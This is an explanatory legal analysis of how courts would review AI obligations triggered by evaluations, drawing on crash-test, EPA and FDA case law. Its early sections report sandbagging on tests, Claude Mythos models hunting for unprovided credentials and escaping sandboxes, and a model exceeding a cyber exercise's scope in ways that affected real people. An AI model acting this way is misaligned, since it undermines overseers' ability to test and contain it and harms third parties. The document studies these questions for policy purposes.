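# How evaluation-based AI obligations fare under judicial review

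## What is an evaluation-based AI duty, and on what grounds can a court strike it down?

An evaluation-based AI duty is a legal obligation that depends on the result of a test on an AI model. The result may determine whether the obligation applies or whether the developer has met it. Such duties are recent and fall mostly on the few companies that train the largest general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They appear in the European Union's AI Act, a few American state laws and bills before Congress. Test-based rules in other fields are much older. A carmaker cannot sell a car in the United States that fails the federal crash standards, and a chemical company in Europe must label a substance according to its toxicity. Companies have fought such rules in court for decades. Litigation over AI tests has barely begun, so the older rulings are the best guide to how courts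 would treat them.

### Evaluations, capabilities and dispositions

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model whose result someone records and uses to judge the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. The narrower meaning suits legal questions better because a court needs a record to review.

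A capability is what a model can do when a skilled tester tries to get it to do it. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". A model that retrieves the flag can do that kind of hacking. A failure is only weak evidence that a model lacks the capability, unless the tester tried hard to draw it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which means having a capability, from performance, which means demonstrating it in a test. A competent model may perform badly because the tester gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. It may also hold back, which researchers call sandbagging.

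A disposition, which researchers mostly call a "propensity", is what a model tends to do when it is free to act otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally contrasts this with what a system can do. A model's tendency to look for and use credentials that nobody gave it is a disposition, while its skill at finding them is a capability. Early versions of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview searched low-level process data for credentials, and in several cases they reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

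Capability and disposition can move in opposite directions. According to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic reported when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 that the model was better at finding software vulnerabilities and less inclined to escape from sandboxes, the closed environments in which testers run a model. A regulator would call the new model more dangerous than the old one if they looked only at capability, and safer if they looked only at disposition.

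A single test can also yield both kinds of finding. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations. The exercise was meant to measure capability, but these runs also gave evidence about disposition. A tester can check whether a model captured the flag by comparing its answer with the right one. Whether an action was out of bounds depends on what the bounds were and how clearly the tester had set them, which a developer's lawyer would probably challenge first.

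Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, offers a more exact version of the contrast. Its standard model for a capability gives the chance of success on a task as

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this shape is wrong for dispositions, because too much caution can ruin a task as surely as too little. They give each task a lower limit and an upper limit and multiply two curves:

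$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_{l}))\,\sigma(a(b_{u} - \theta))$$

Here θ is the strength of the disposition, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. Success is likely only between the limits.

Their simplest illustration is a model that prefers red things to blue ones and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red produces the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A model with a slight preference can therefore fail the first item and pass the second, so its raw failure rate depends on the amounts the tester chose. Raw scores on capability benchmarks have this weakness too, but the methods for correcting it are more developed there.

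Dispositions may still be measurable. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. They tested colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and the habit of answering without knowing, which are some way from the deception and permission-breaking that worry legislators. Romero and colleagues have since extended the method to 28 traits. To check their labels, they asked a language model to identify the correct band for each test item on a seven-level scale, without seeing the band the item was built around. It matched both ends of the band exactly for 30.5% of 8,374 items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This check did not measure any model's dispositions, but it gives some idea of how rough the instruments still are.

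### Three ways a law can use a test

A law can impose extra duties on a developer when its model performs above a set level on a test. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, had such a clause. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the clause as covering any model whose training was large enough that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act also bases some duties on a finding about performance. Its additional duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

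Alternatively, a law can require the developer to run tests and report them, without attaching any consequence to the score. Most of the American state laws work this way. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, under which large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new model, a report with risk assessments. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would similarly make large developers publish how they weigh assessment results in deciding whether to deploy. A developer can violate such a rule by failing to test or publish, but not merely by having a model that scores badly.

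The strictest rules use an evaluation as a condition of release, so the developer may not put the model on the market until it passes. Crash standards for cars work this way, but frontier AI has little that compares. The closest example is probably the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, says the code requires developers to repeat their risk assessment and mitigation until every identified risk is acceptable. But the developer writes the criteria for "acceptable", and companies may ignore the code and show that they comply with the AI Act by other means, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

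A company can also impose such a condition on itself. In the system card (the published test report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. No law compelled that decision, so a court had no government act to review.

These uses lead to different lawsuits. A company that only has to publish its results will tend to argue that the duty is unclear, or that the government is forcing it to speak. Once a score can hurt the company, it has reason to challenge who ran the test, whether a second run would give the same answer, and whether anyone listened to its objections. American judges also expect more procedure when an official decision does more harm to its target, so a release condition needs the firmest support of the three.

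### Why a compute threshold is a screen

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs). The American state laws set it at 10²⁶ operations and the EU AI Act at 10²⁵. Engineers estimate the figure for an ordinary language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the American threshold.

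A compute threshold is not an evaluation, because a developer can calculate training compute without running the model. That also makes it attractive, since a developer can work out before training begins whether the law will apply, whereas it can usually measure capabilities only afterwards. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out. In most AI laws, the threshold determines which developers must evaluate their models, much as a health service might use age to invite every woman over 50 for a mammogram.

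Thresholds of this kind become outdated. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "supercomputer" by its theoretical operations per second. Commercial machines soon exceeded the threshold, the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became useless. That threshold covered too many machines, but an AI threshold could well cover too few models, as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less training.

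### Which grounds apply to which act

The arguments open to a challenger depend on who made the rule and on what kind of act it is.

| Kind of act | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Vagueness, due process and other constitutional limits; no arbitrariness review | Competence, legal certainty, proportionality, with wide latitude for the legislature |
| General rule made by an agency or the Commission | Lack of authority, arbitrariness, vagueness, due process | Competence, manifest error, legal certainty, proportionality |
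| Decision about one company or model | The same four grounds, with due process at its strongest | The same four grounds, plus rights of defence |
| Voluntary guidance | Usually no review | Usually no review |

In the United States, an AI duty is subject to arbitrary-and-capricious review if a federal agency imposes it, but not if Congress or a state legislature does. Under this review, which comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court examines whether the agency considered the relevant matters and gave reasons that fit the evidence. An agency that chose 10²⁶ as a threshold would therefore have to explain why, whereas a legislature could choose it because it is a round number and give no explanation.

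Statutes have this protection but are slow to pass. Agency rules can also take a long time. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites estimates of six months to over four years for a single rule. Guidance mostly escapes review because American courts hear challenges only to final agency action, which normally means action with legal consequences. If an agency treats its "voluntary" guidance as binding, that guidance may become open to review.

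An agency lacks authority when it does something no statute empowers it to do. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined "small electric motor" to include motors of up to three horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer owe agencies that deference and would choose the better reading themselves, unless Congress had clearly left the definition to the agency. Courts would likewise not owe deference to an agency that had to define "frontier model" without such an instruction from Congress.

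Two further doctrines limit what Congress can delegate to an agency. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation for rules of great economic or political significance. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is lenient, and the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935.

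A rule is vague if it does not tell people what it requires, or if it lets enforcers decide case by case. Procedural due process is the constitutional right to notice and a fair chance to be heard before the government takes away liberty or property. It matters mainly for decisions about a particular company, since those affected by a general rule are usually heard through public comment.

European Union law has a rough counterpart for each ground, though its terms can mislead. An EU "regulation" such as the AI Act is a statute, not an agency rule. Competence means an institution may act only within the powers given to it by the treaties or the parent law. When courts review a complex technical judgment, they look for a manifest error of assessment, checking the facts and reasoning without redoing the science. Legal certainty requires rules to be clear and their application foreseeable. Rights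 of defence entitle a company to see the case against it and reply before an adverse decision. Proportionality, which has no close American equivalent in this field, requires a measure to suit its aim and burden people no more than necessary to achieve it. EU judges apply this test even to legislation, though lightly.

A court can also strike down a rule because it violates free-speech protections, or a state rule because federal law displaces it, however good the rule's test is.

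These grounds suggest that rules based on reproducible measures of capability should be easier to defend in court than rules based on judgments of disposition. The argument is that a developer can run a capability test in advance, another tester can repeat it, and a judge can follow the result, which helps a government answer charges of arbitrariness, vagueness and unfair procedure. The counterarguments are that courts often defer to experts on uncertain science, and that a test can give consistent results while measuring the wrong thing.

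## How much scientific uncertainty do American courts accept in a test-based rule?

American courts accept a great deal of scientific uncertainty if the agency admits it and explains why it went ahead. They are much less forgiving when an agency ignores a serious objection or applies a test to something the test does not fit. Courts consider both questions under arbitrary-and-capricious review, where judges still start from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a case about seat belts and airbags.

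### What the judges check

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, called "passive restraints" because they protect people who take no action themselves. A court had accepted the case for passive restraints in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* in 1972. The department's road-safety agency, NHTSA, expected airbags in 60% of new cars. But by 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of them, mostly belts that a driver could detach and leave that way. NHTSA dropped the requirement because it could no longer reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use. Insurers challenged the decision and won in the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co* (1983).

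The review works like this. Judges take the reasons the agency gave when it acted and the evidence it had at the time. They check that the agency examined the relevant data, and that a rational connection links what it found to what it chose. They do not pick the policy they would have preferred, and they do not rescue the agency with arguments that its lawyers thought of later. Normally a rule fails if:

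- the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- it entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had;
- its explanation is too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view.

NHTSA's worst mistake was failing to address an airbag requirement in its published reasons. Requiring airbags was the obvious response if detachable belts were ineffective, and NHTSA itself still regarded airbags as effective. All nine justices found this omission arbitrary.

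The justices split 5–4 over the belts, and that part of the case bears more closely on AI evaluations. Surveys had found that belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts. NHTSA discounted them because those cars also had a device that stopped the engine from starting with the belt undone, and because the buyers were not typical. The majority did not disturb that judgment, because in its view judges should hesitate to intrude on questions such as whether a field study generalises. An agency that has to decide whether a model's laboratory score carries over to real use could expect similar deference.

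But the majority also faulted NHTSA for not addressing how inertia might increase belt use. Once a driver reconnects an automatic belt, it keeps working without further effort. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, which gave some reason to expect that automatic belts would increase use. The four dissenters thought NHTSA's explanation adequate, if "by no means a model".

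The Supreme Court accepted that an agency may act under serious uncertainty, even without direct evidence for its conclusion, but it did not accept "substantial uncertainty" as a substitute for an explanation. An agency has to discuss the evidence it has and usually has to justify acting before it looks for more. The same standard applies to making and repealing a rule, so a government that repealed an AI testing duty would also have to give reasons. The Court only sent the matter back to NHTSA, which could in principle have reached the same result with better reasons.

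### Predictions at the frontier of science

Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the Supreme Court upheld a much bolder assumption in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), with all eight participating justices agreeing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain long-lived reactor waste would never leak once it was buried and sealed. The Commission conceded that this "zero release" assumption was uncertain, since a geological fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion could let water into the repository. It described the evidence that a suitable site existed as "tentative but favorable".

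Government lawyers often quote that opinion's statement that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise at the frontiers of science. But the Court gave two other reasons for upholding the zero-release assumption, and both narrow the ruling. The Commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose, which did not include choosing a disposal site or method. The zero was also a single entry in a table that was deliberately pessimistic elsewhere, assuming, for instance, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. Nobody seriously disputed that zero release was the more likely outcome, which also helped the Commission. An agency that barred an AI model from release because of one uncertain number would have only its expertise to rely on.

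A prediction that a court accepts can still be wrong. More than forty years later, the United States still has no permanent storage site for spent fuel from commercial reactors.

Congress often wants agencies to act before the science has settled. Davis's *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law* describes the clean air and clean water laws of the early 1970s as authorising regulation based on findings from the frontiers of inquiry. Judicial deference to such findings could help a rule about dispositions as much as a rule about capabilities, or more, because the science of dispositions is less settled. That deference less clearly extends to forecasts of how a company will behave, like the one at issue in *Anthropic v. Department of War*.

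The Supreme Court has since applied a relaxed standard to thin data as well. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Federal Communications Commission had loosened its limits on media ownership after predicting, from poor data, little harm to ownership by women and minorities. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* reports that the Commission acknowledged the gaps in its data and asked for further studies. Commenters supplied little, according to the Regulatory Review's *Returning to Agency Deference in Communications Law* (2021), and the justices unanimously found that the Commission had considered what it received and stayed within a "zone of reasonableness".

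Lawyers disagree about how much that decision changed. The Regulatory Review calls it unremarkable, while the Federalist Society's *Arbitrary and Capricious Review at the Court* treats it as a move away from the "hard look" that courts took at agency reasoning after *State Farm*. On either reading, an agency regulating AI does not need to have run the perfect study, but it should be able to show that it asked for one.

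*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) uses stronger language about deference. A federal board had approved a railway in Utah's Uinta Basin without fully studying the effects of oil drilling at one end of the line and refining at the other, and a lower court faulted the board for this. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, holding that courts owe agencies "substantial" deference in such cases, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one.

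Relying on *Seven County* to defend an AI threshold would be risky. The case arose under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not require a particular decision. *US Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide Substantial Deference to Agencies*, by the law firm Jones Day, contrasts NEPA with statutes that impose substantive limits, such as the Clean Air Act. A rule that kept a model off the market would look more like the Clean Air Act.

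### Objections that the agency left unanswered

Judicial deference protects the answers an agency gives, so it does little for an agency that has not answered a question. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) imposed a single plan on 23 states whose air pollution drifts into neighbouring states, based on the most cost-effective controls for the 23 as a group. Commenters asked what would happen if some states dropped out. By the time the dispute reached the Supreme Court, other courts had removed 12 of the 23 from the plan.

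In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the government admitted at the hearing that it could not say with certainty whether the same analysis would produce the same controls if the rule covered fewer states. The majority wrote that there might be an explanation, but "it does not appear in the final rule" (quoted in JD Supra). The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program says the likely defect was that the agency did not respond reasonably to comments.

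Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the objection had no substance. According to Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks EPA's cross-state air pollution plan* (2024), she argued that the limits did not depend significantly on the number of states. She also complained that the majority had developed its theory during oral argument and then blamed the EPA for not answering it earlier. If she was right, the EPA might have saved the plan by adding a few paragraphs to the final rule.

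*Ohio* is weaker authority than its tone suggests because the 5–4 vote only paused enforcement while the litigation continued, as SCOTUSblog's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* records. But another agency could easily repeat the EPA's mistake. Suppose an agency sets a capability threshold after testing twenty models, and a developer asks whether the threshold still makes sense once half the test questions have leaked into training data. Even if the agency has a good answer in its files, it needs to put that answer in the rule.

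### Who decides what counts as a "dangerous capability"?

*Loper Bright*, decided the day after *Ohio*, ended judicial deference to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes. An agency's reading can still persuade judges, especially if it is long-standing or draws on technical knowledge, and courts still review agencies' fact-finding and policy choices deferentially. The decision also recognised that Congress can give an agency discretion, either by expressly telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

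The court's role in reviewing an AI rule therefore depends a good deal on whether the statute tells the agency to define its key term. If a statute places duties on developers of models with "dangerous capabilities" and leaves the phrase undefined, a developer could argue that finding known flaws in old software is not dangerous, and a judge would have to settle the question. If the statute instead directs the agency to define dangerous capabilities by rule, considering the scale and likelihood of harm, the judge would ask whether the agency's definition falls within that instruction and whether its reasons hold up. Under either version, the agency keeps its usual latitude in deciding whether a particular model has the capability, because that is a finding of fact.

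No federal agency has a clear instruction of that kind for frontier models. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that requiring approval before release would need new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Congress could use that legislation to delegate the authority explicitly.

### When the agency's idea of good evidence seems to shift

AI evaluations change quickly, and an agency may well demand more next year than it suggested this year. The closest recent Supreme Court case is about flavoured vaping liquids. Under a 2009 statute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse a new tobacco product unless the maker shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA must weigh smokers who might quit against non-smokers who might start. The agency brought e-cigarettes under the statute in 2016. By the September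 2020 deadline, more than 500 companies had applied to sell about 6.5 million products.

The companies thought they knew what the FDA wanted. In a slide at a 2018 public meeting, the FDA had promised that it would require "no specific studies". In its 2019 guidance, it said that long-term studies were unnecessary, that literature reviews and observational studies might be enough, and that companies could choose which products to compare theirs with if they justified the choice. The FDA also described the companies' marketing plans, which set out how they would keep products away from minors, as "critical".

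In July 2021, an internal FDA memo said an application had a "fatal flaw" if it had neither a randomised controlled trial nor a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time. A more flexible memo followed in August, but the FDA withdrew it eight days later and soon began refusing applications in bulk. Two of the companies, Triton and Vapetasia, had relied on a literature review, and Vapetasia had added a survey in which about 83% of respondents credited e-cigarettes with helping them quit smoking. The FDA wanted robust evidence that the companies' fruit, candy and dessert flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco flavour did. To save time, it had not evaluated their marketing plans.

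The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had led applicants to expect one standard and then applied another. The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). It applied the change-in-position doctrine, under which a court first asks whether an agency has departed from an existing policy. If it has, the agency must show that it knew it was changing course, give good reasons, and take account of anyone who had seriously relied on the old policy.

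The justices found that the FDA had not changed its position on scientific evidence. The agency had never committed to accepting any particular kind of study, and it had warned that literature reviews were a "less robust form of support". The companies' own review had found too little evidence to tell whether flavours helped people quit. Vapetasia's survey was not tied to the company's products.

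The guidance had never explicitly told companies to compare their flavours with tobacco flavour, but the justices saw the comparison as a natural consequence of what the FDA had written, and noted that the companies had tried to make it in their applications. The FDA denied having used the "fatal flaw" memo, and courts presume that officials act properly unless a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith.

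The FDA won partly because its guidance was noncommittal. Justice Alito described an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance", though Justice Sotomayor wrote separately to reject that description. Had the FDA published an exact protocol and then refused applicants who followed it, the companies would have had a much stronger case. A precise AI evaluation standard likewise helps developers by giving them more to hold the agency to, so precision may not always make a rule easier for the regulator to defend.

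The FDA no longer disputed that ignoring the companies' marketing plans was an error. It argued only that the error had made no difference, since it had rejected other companies with similar plans. The Fifth Circuit had held that an error is harmless only if the law would have compelled the same decision anyway. The Supreme Court found that too strict, because an error can also be harmless when it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. But the justices suggested that the FDA's test might be too lenient, and sent the question back to the Fifth Circuit without deciding it.

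They also left open whether the FDA should have made its evidence requirement through public rulemaking. In June 2026, a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel in *VDX Distro v. United States Food & Drug Administration* treated the comparison with tobacco flavour as a method for applying the 2009 statute, not as a "tobacco product standard", for which the statute has a separate rulemaking procedure. Eight weeks later, a Fifth Circuit panel held in *NicQuid v. Food & Drug Administration* that the same comparison was a binding rule, and that the Administrative Procedure Act required the FDA to give notice and take public comments before adopting it. The panel vacated the FDA's refusal. *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials*, by the law firm Keller and Heckman, says the dispute is now over whether the FDA may require comparative evidence from every applicant without first seeking comment, rather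 than whether it may consider such evidence at all. An AI agency that raised its testing demands one model at a time could face the same objection.

### Tests that did not fit, and data that were too thin

Courts sometimes reject the technical finding itself. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the EPA had put MDI, an ingredient of polyurethane foam, on a list of high-risk air pollutants. The agency had used a generic computer model to estimate how far the chemical would spread. The model treated pollutants as gases, but MDI does not stay a gas at ordinary outdoor temperatures. The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that hears many challenges to federal rules, accepted that every model simplifies, but it struck down the listing because this model had no rational relationship to MDI's known behaviour.

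The EPA's model had a validity problem, which getting the same answer on every run would not have fixed. An agency regulating AI would invite the same challenge if it applied a test designed for general chatbots to a model that designs proteins.

The Fifth Circuit was harsher in *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), overturning the Commission's ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation in homes and schools. The Commission had imposed the ban partly because formaldehyde might cause cancer. Its risk estimate depended heavily on one experiment, in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal tumours after breathing the gas at concentrations far above those in houses. Much of its data on houses came from residents who had complained. Among other criticisms, the court objected that 20 fewer rats with tumours would have changed the predicted risk drastically.

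That criticism is statistically weak. With 103 tumours among 240 animals, the rate is 43% and the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way, or 15 rats. Chance alone would seldom lower the count by 20. Extrapolating from heavily dosed rats to people in ordinary homes was a far greater source of doubt, and a larger experiment at the same dose would not have resolved it. Judges can be wrong about which uncertainty matters, so it helps for an agency to explain this to them.

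The Fifth Circuit also applied a different standard in *Gulf South*. The consumer safety statute required "substantial evidence" for the Commission's findings, which the court read as requiring closer scrutiny than arbitrary-and-capricious review. A year later, the D.C. Circuit held in an opinion by then-Judge Scalia that the two standards require the same factual support. If Congress put "substantial evidence" in an AI statute, it would be choosing between these approaches, perhaps without meaning to.

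### Showing the data before the rule is final

In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent back an EPA rule that limited dust from new cement plants. The EPA had based the limits on emissions tests but disclosed how it did them only after issuing the rule. Manufacturers then found what they considered serious errors. The court reasoned that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. Agencies have since had to publish the main studies behind a proposal in time for people to comment on them.

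The legal basis for this disclosure duty is weaker than its age suggests. The Administrative Procedure Act requires notice of the proposed rule or of the issues involved, and does not mention data. Five years after *Portland Cement*, the Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee* that courts generally may not add procedures to those in the statute. When the D.C. Circuit enforced the disclosure duty against the Federal Communications Commission in 2008, then-Judge Kavanaugh wrote separately that the duty was inconsistent with the Act's text. He is now on the Supreme Court, where he wrote the Court's opinions in *Prometheus* and *Seven County*.

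The D.C. Circuit still applies the duty, so an agency would be rash to assume it will disappear. Congress can also remove the doubt for a given field, as it did in 1977 when it wrote a similar requirement into the Clean Air Act.

### The record behind an AI capability threshold

Suppose Congress told an agency to define dangerous hacking capabilities, and the agency proposed that any model able to solve 40% of 200 practice break-ins must meet security requirements before release. The 40% threshold would probably be the hardest part to defend. The record would need evidence linking scores to results outside the test, such as how models with different scores had performed against realistic networks. The agency could admit that the link is loose and explain why it preferred to act early. It would also have to discuss the obvious alternatives, including a compute threshold and a higher or lower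 score.

The record should then describe the test in enough detail for someone else to run it, including the tools, time and number of attempts each model gets. It should also give the margin of error near the threshold, identify the kinds of model the tasks do not suit, and describe how the rule treats them.

Disclosure is harder for an AI evaluation than it was for cement dust tests. If the agency publishes all 200 tasks, developers can train on them and the scores lose their meaning. It could instead publish the method, the results and a sample of tasks, and let developers' experts inspect the rest in confidence. No court has yet ruled on whether that would satisfy *Portland Cement* for an AI evaluation. The agency would need to explain in the rule why it withheld the tasks, since a developer is almost certain to raise the issue.

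Finally, the tasks will become outdated. Replacing them with harder ones, or allowing more attempts, could change which models cross the threshold, and after *NicQuid* an agency would be unwise to make either change through an internal memo. Yet Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. The agency could address this by putting its method for replacing tasks through public comment at the start, including how it will check that a score of 40% on the new set is roughly equivalent to 40% on the old one.

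## Must a regulatory test give the same result when it is repeated?

Two competent testers can run the same evaluation on the same AI model and get different scores. If the score triggers a legal duty, the developer will probably argue that the duty depends on luck. American courts have heard versions of that argument about tests involving crash dummies, truck brakes, water fleas and wood stoves. The argument succeeded where a statute required an objective test. In other cases, agencies have won by measuring the variation and explaining why it was acceptable.

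### The crash dummy with an unspecified neck

The main authority for strict repeatability is the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972), an earlier case in the airbag dispute that reached the Supreme Court in *State Farm*. NHTSA had issued Standard 208, which would have required passive restraints in every new car built from August 1975. The standard called for crashing a car with dummies inside into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour, hitting it from the side at 20, and rolling it over at 30. Instrument readings from the dummies had to stay within set limits. For example, the chest could not decelerate at more than 60 times the acceleration of gravity, except for very brief peaks.

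Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers challenged the standard and lost most of their arguments. The court held that NHTSA could require technology that did not yet exist, and that it could prefer airbags to seat belts, since only 20% to 30% of people used their lap belts. But the carmakers won their challenge to the test dummy.

The vehicle safety statute of 1966 requires every safety standard to be "stated in objective terms". The judges read three requirements into those words:

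- the test must be capable of giving identical results when someone duplicates the conditions exactly;
- a rational test procedure must be able to show decisively whether a car complies;
- compliance must depend on instrument readings, not on human opinion.

They took this definition from comments that the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had sent to NHTSA. By the time of the case, the Center was asking the court not to strike the standard down.

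NHTSA's dummy failed because its specification left too much undefined. The specification came from the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose own subcommittee regarded it as a guide for research. It allowed the dummy's neck to be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. Two dummies that met the specification could record very different chest decelerations. The specification required a pliable covering on the head but set no thickness for it. NHTSA claimed that the dummy was the best available, but never that it was fully objective.

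NHTSA did promise not to hold a failed test against a carmaker if the company's own tests were sound and showed compliance, and if the dummies had caused the different result. The court called this promise "illusory", because officials would still have to judge whether the company had tested properly and whether the dummies were to blame. Carmakers certified their own cars and faced fines and a ban on sales if they were wrong, so they needed to know in advance that the government's test would give the same result as theirs.

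The court struck down the paragraph that specified the dummy and postponed the passive-restraint duty until a reasonable time after NHTSA wrote a better specification. *Chrysler* is a ruling about reproducibility, and the court did not decide whether the dummy was a valid predictor of injuries to people or whether the standard was unconstitutionally vague.

Judge Miller dissented from the ruling on the dummy. The statute mentions "motor vehicle safety standards" and "methods for inspecting and testing" separately, and it requires only the standards to be objective. Miller took "objective" to mean just measurable, which a limit on chest deceleration plainly was. Miller also objected that the majority's definition would rule out the rollover test, in which an inspector checks whether any part of the dummy has ended up outside the car. The majority answered in a footnote that simple visual observation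 is objective if it leaves no room for disagreement. On that reading, checking whether an AI model has captured a flag would probably qualify, but a grader's opinion that the model was being deceptive probably would not.

The judges also disagreed about who should develop the test. The majority thought it unfair to make a company develop a new safety device and the instrument for measuring it at the same time. Miller expected dummies to improve alongside airbags, and thought NHTSA needed to settle the final test only a reasonable time before the deadline. A legislature faces the same choice if it wants to regulate an AI capability for which nobody has yet built a good evaluation. Under Miller's reading, it could impose the duty now and settle the test later, but under the majority's it would have to wait until a test existed.

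### How identical is "identical"?

*Chrysler* had a limited effect. In the interim, NHTSA was requiring front seat belts linked to the ignition by an interlock, and it wanted the belts for the driver and the right front passenger to meet the same dummy-based injury limits. Both sides accepted that the dummy test was invalid under *Chrysler*, but Ford argued that the whole amendment had to go back to the agency. The Sixth Circuit removed only the dummy test in *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973). The belts would instead have to meet an older standard, which covered such things as the width and breaking strength of the webbing. The interlock requirement survived largely because this usable test already existed.

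In 1973 NHTSA also created a new part of the federal regulations, Part 572, for crash dummy designs, and issued much more detailed requirements for a dummy called Hybrid II. *The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*, by Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly, describes what the agency has since come to expect for a dummy: a complete set of engineering drawings, a manual for taking it apart and putting it together, and a series of calibration tests, such as dropping the head and bending the neck. Technicians typically run these tests immediately before and after each crash.

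NHTSA measures the remaining variation with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of repeated results divided by their average. It has historically treated anything up to 5% as excellent and anything over 10% as unacceptable. Rhule and colleagues report a trial in which two copies of a side-impact dummy went through each calibration test five times. Most measurements varied by less than 5%, although one dummy reached 9.3% in a blow to the shoulder. So although the strict American rule demands identical results, in practice NHTSA accepts a coefficient of variation of up to 10% in its dummies.

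Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If Congress put "objective terms" into an AI statute, a developer could cite *Chrysler* and argue that no test of a language model gives identical results. The better answer is probably that the *Chrysler* judges objected to variation that NHTSA could have removed by specifying the test dummy's neck, chest and head. An agency that specified every test condition it could and averaged the results over many runs would be in a much stronger position.

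### Conditions that nobody can hold still

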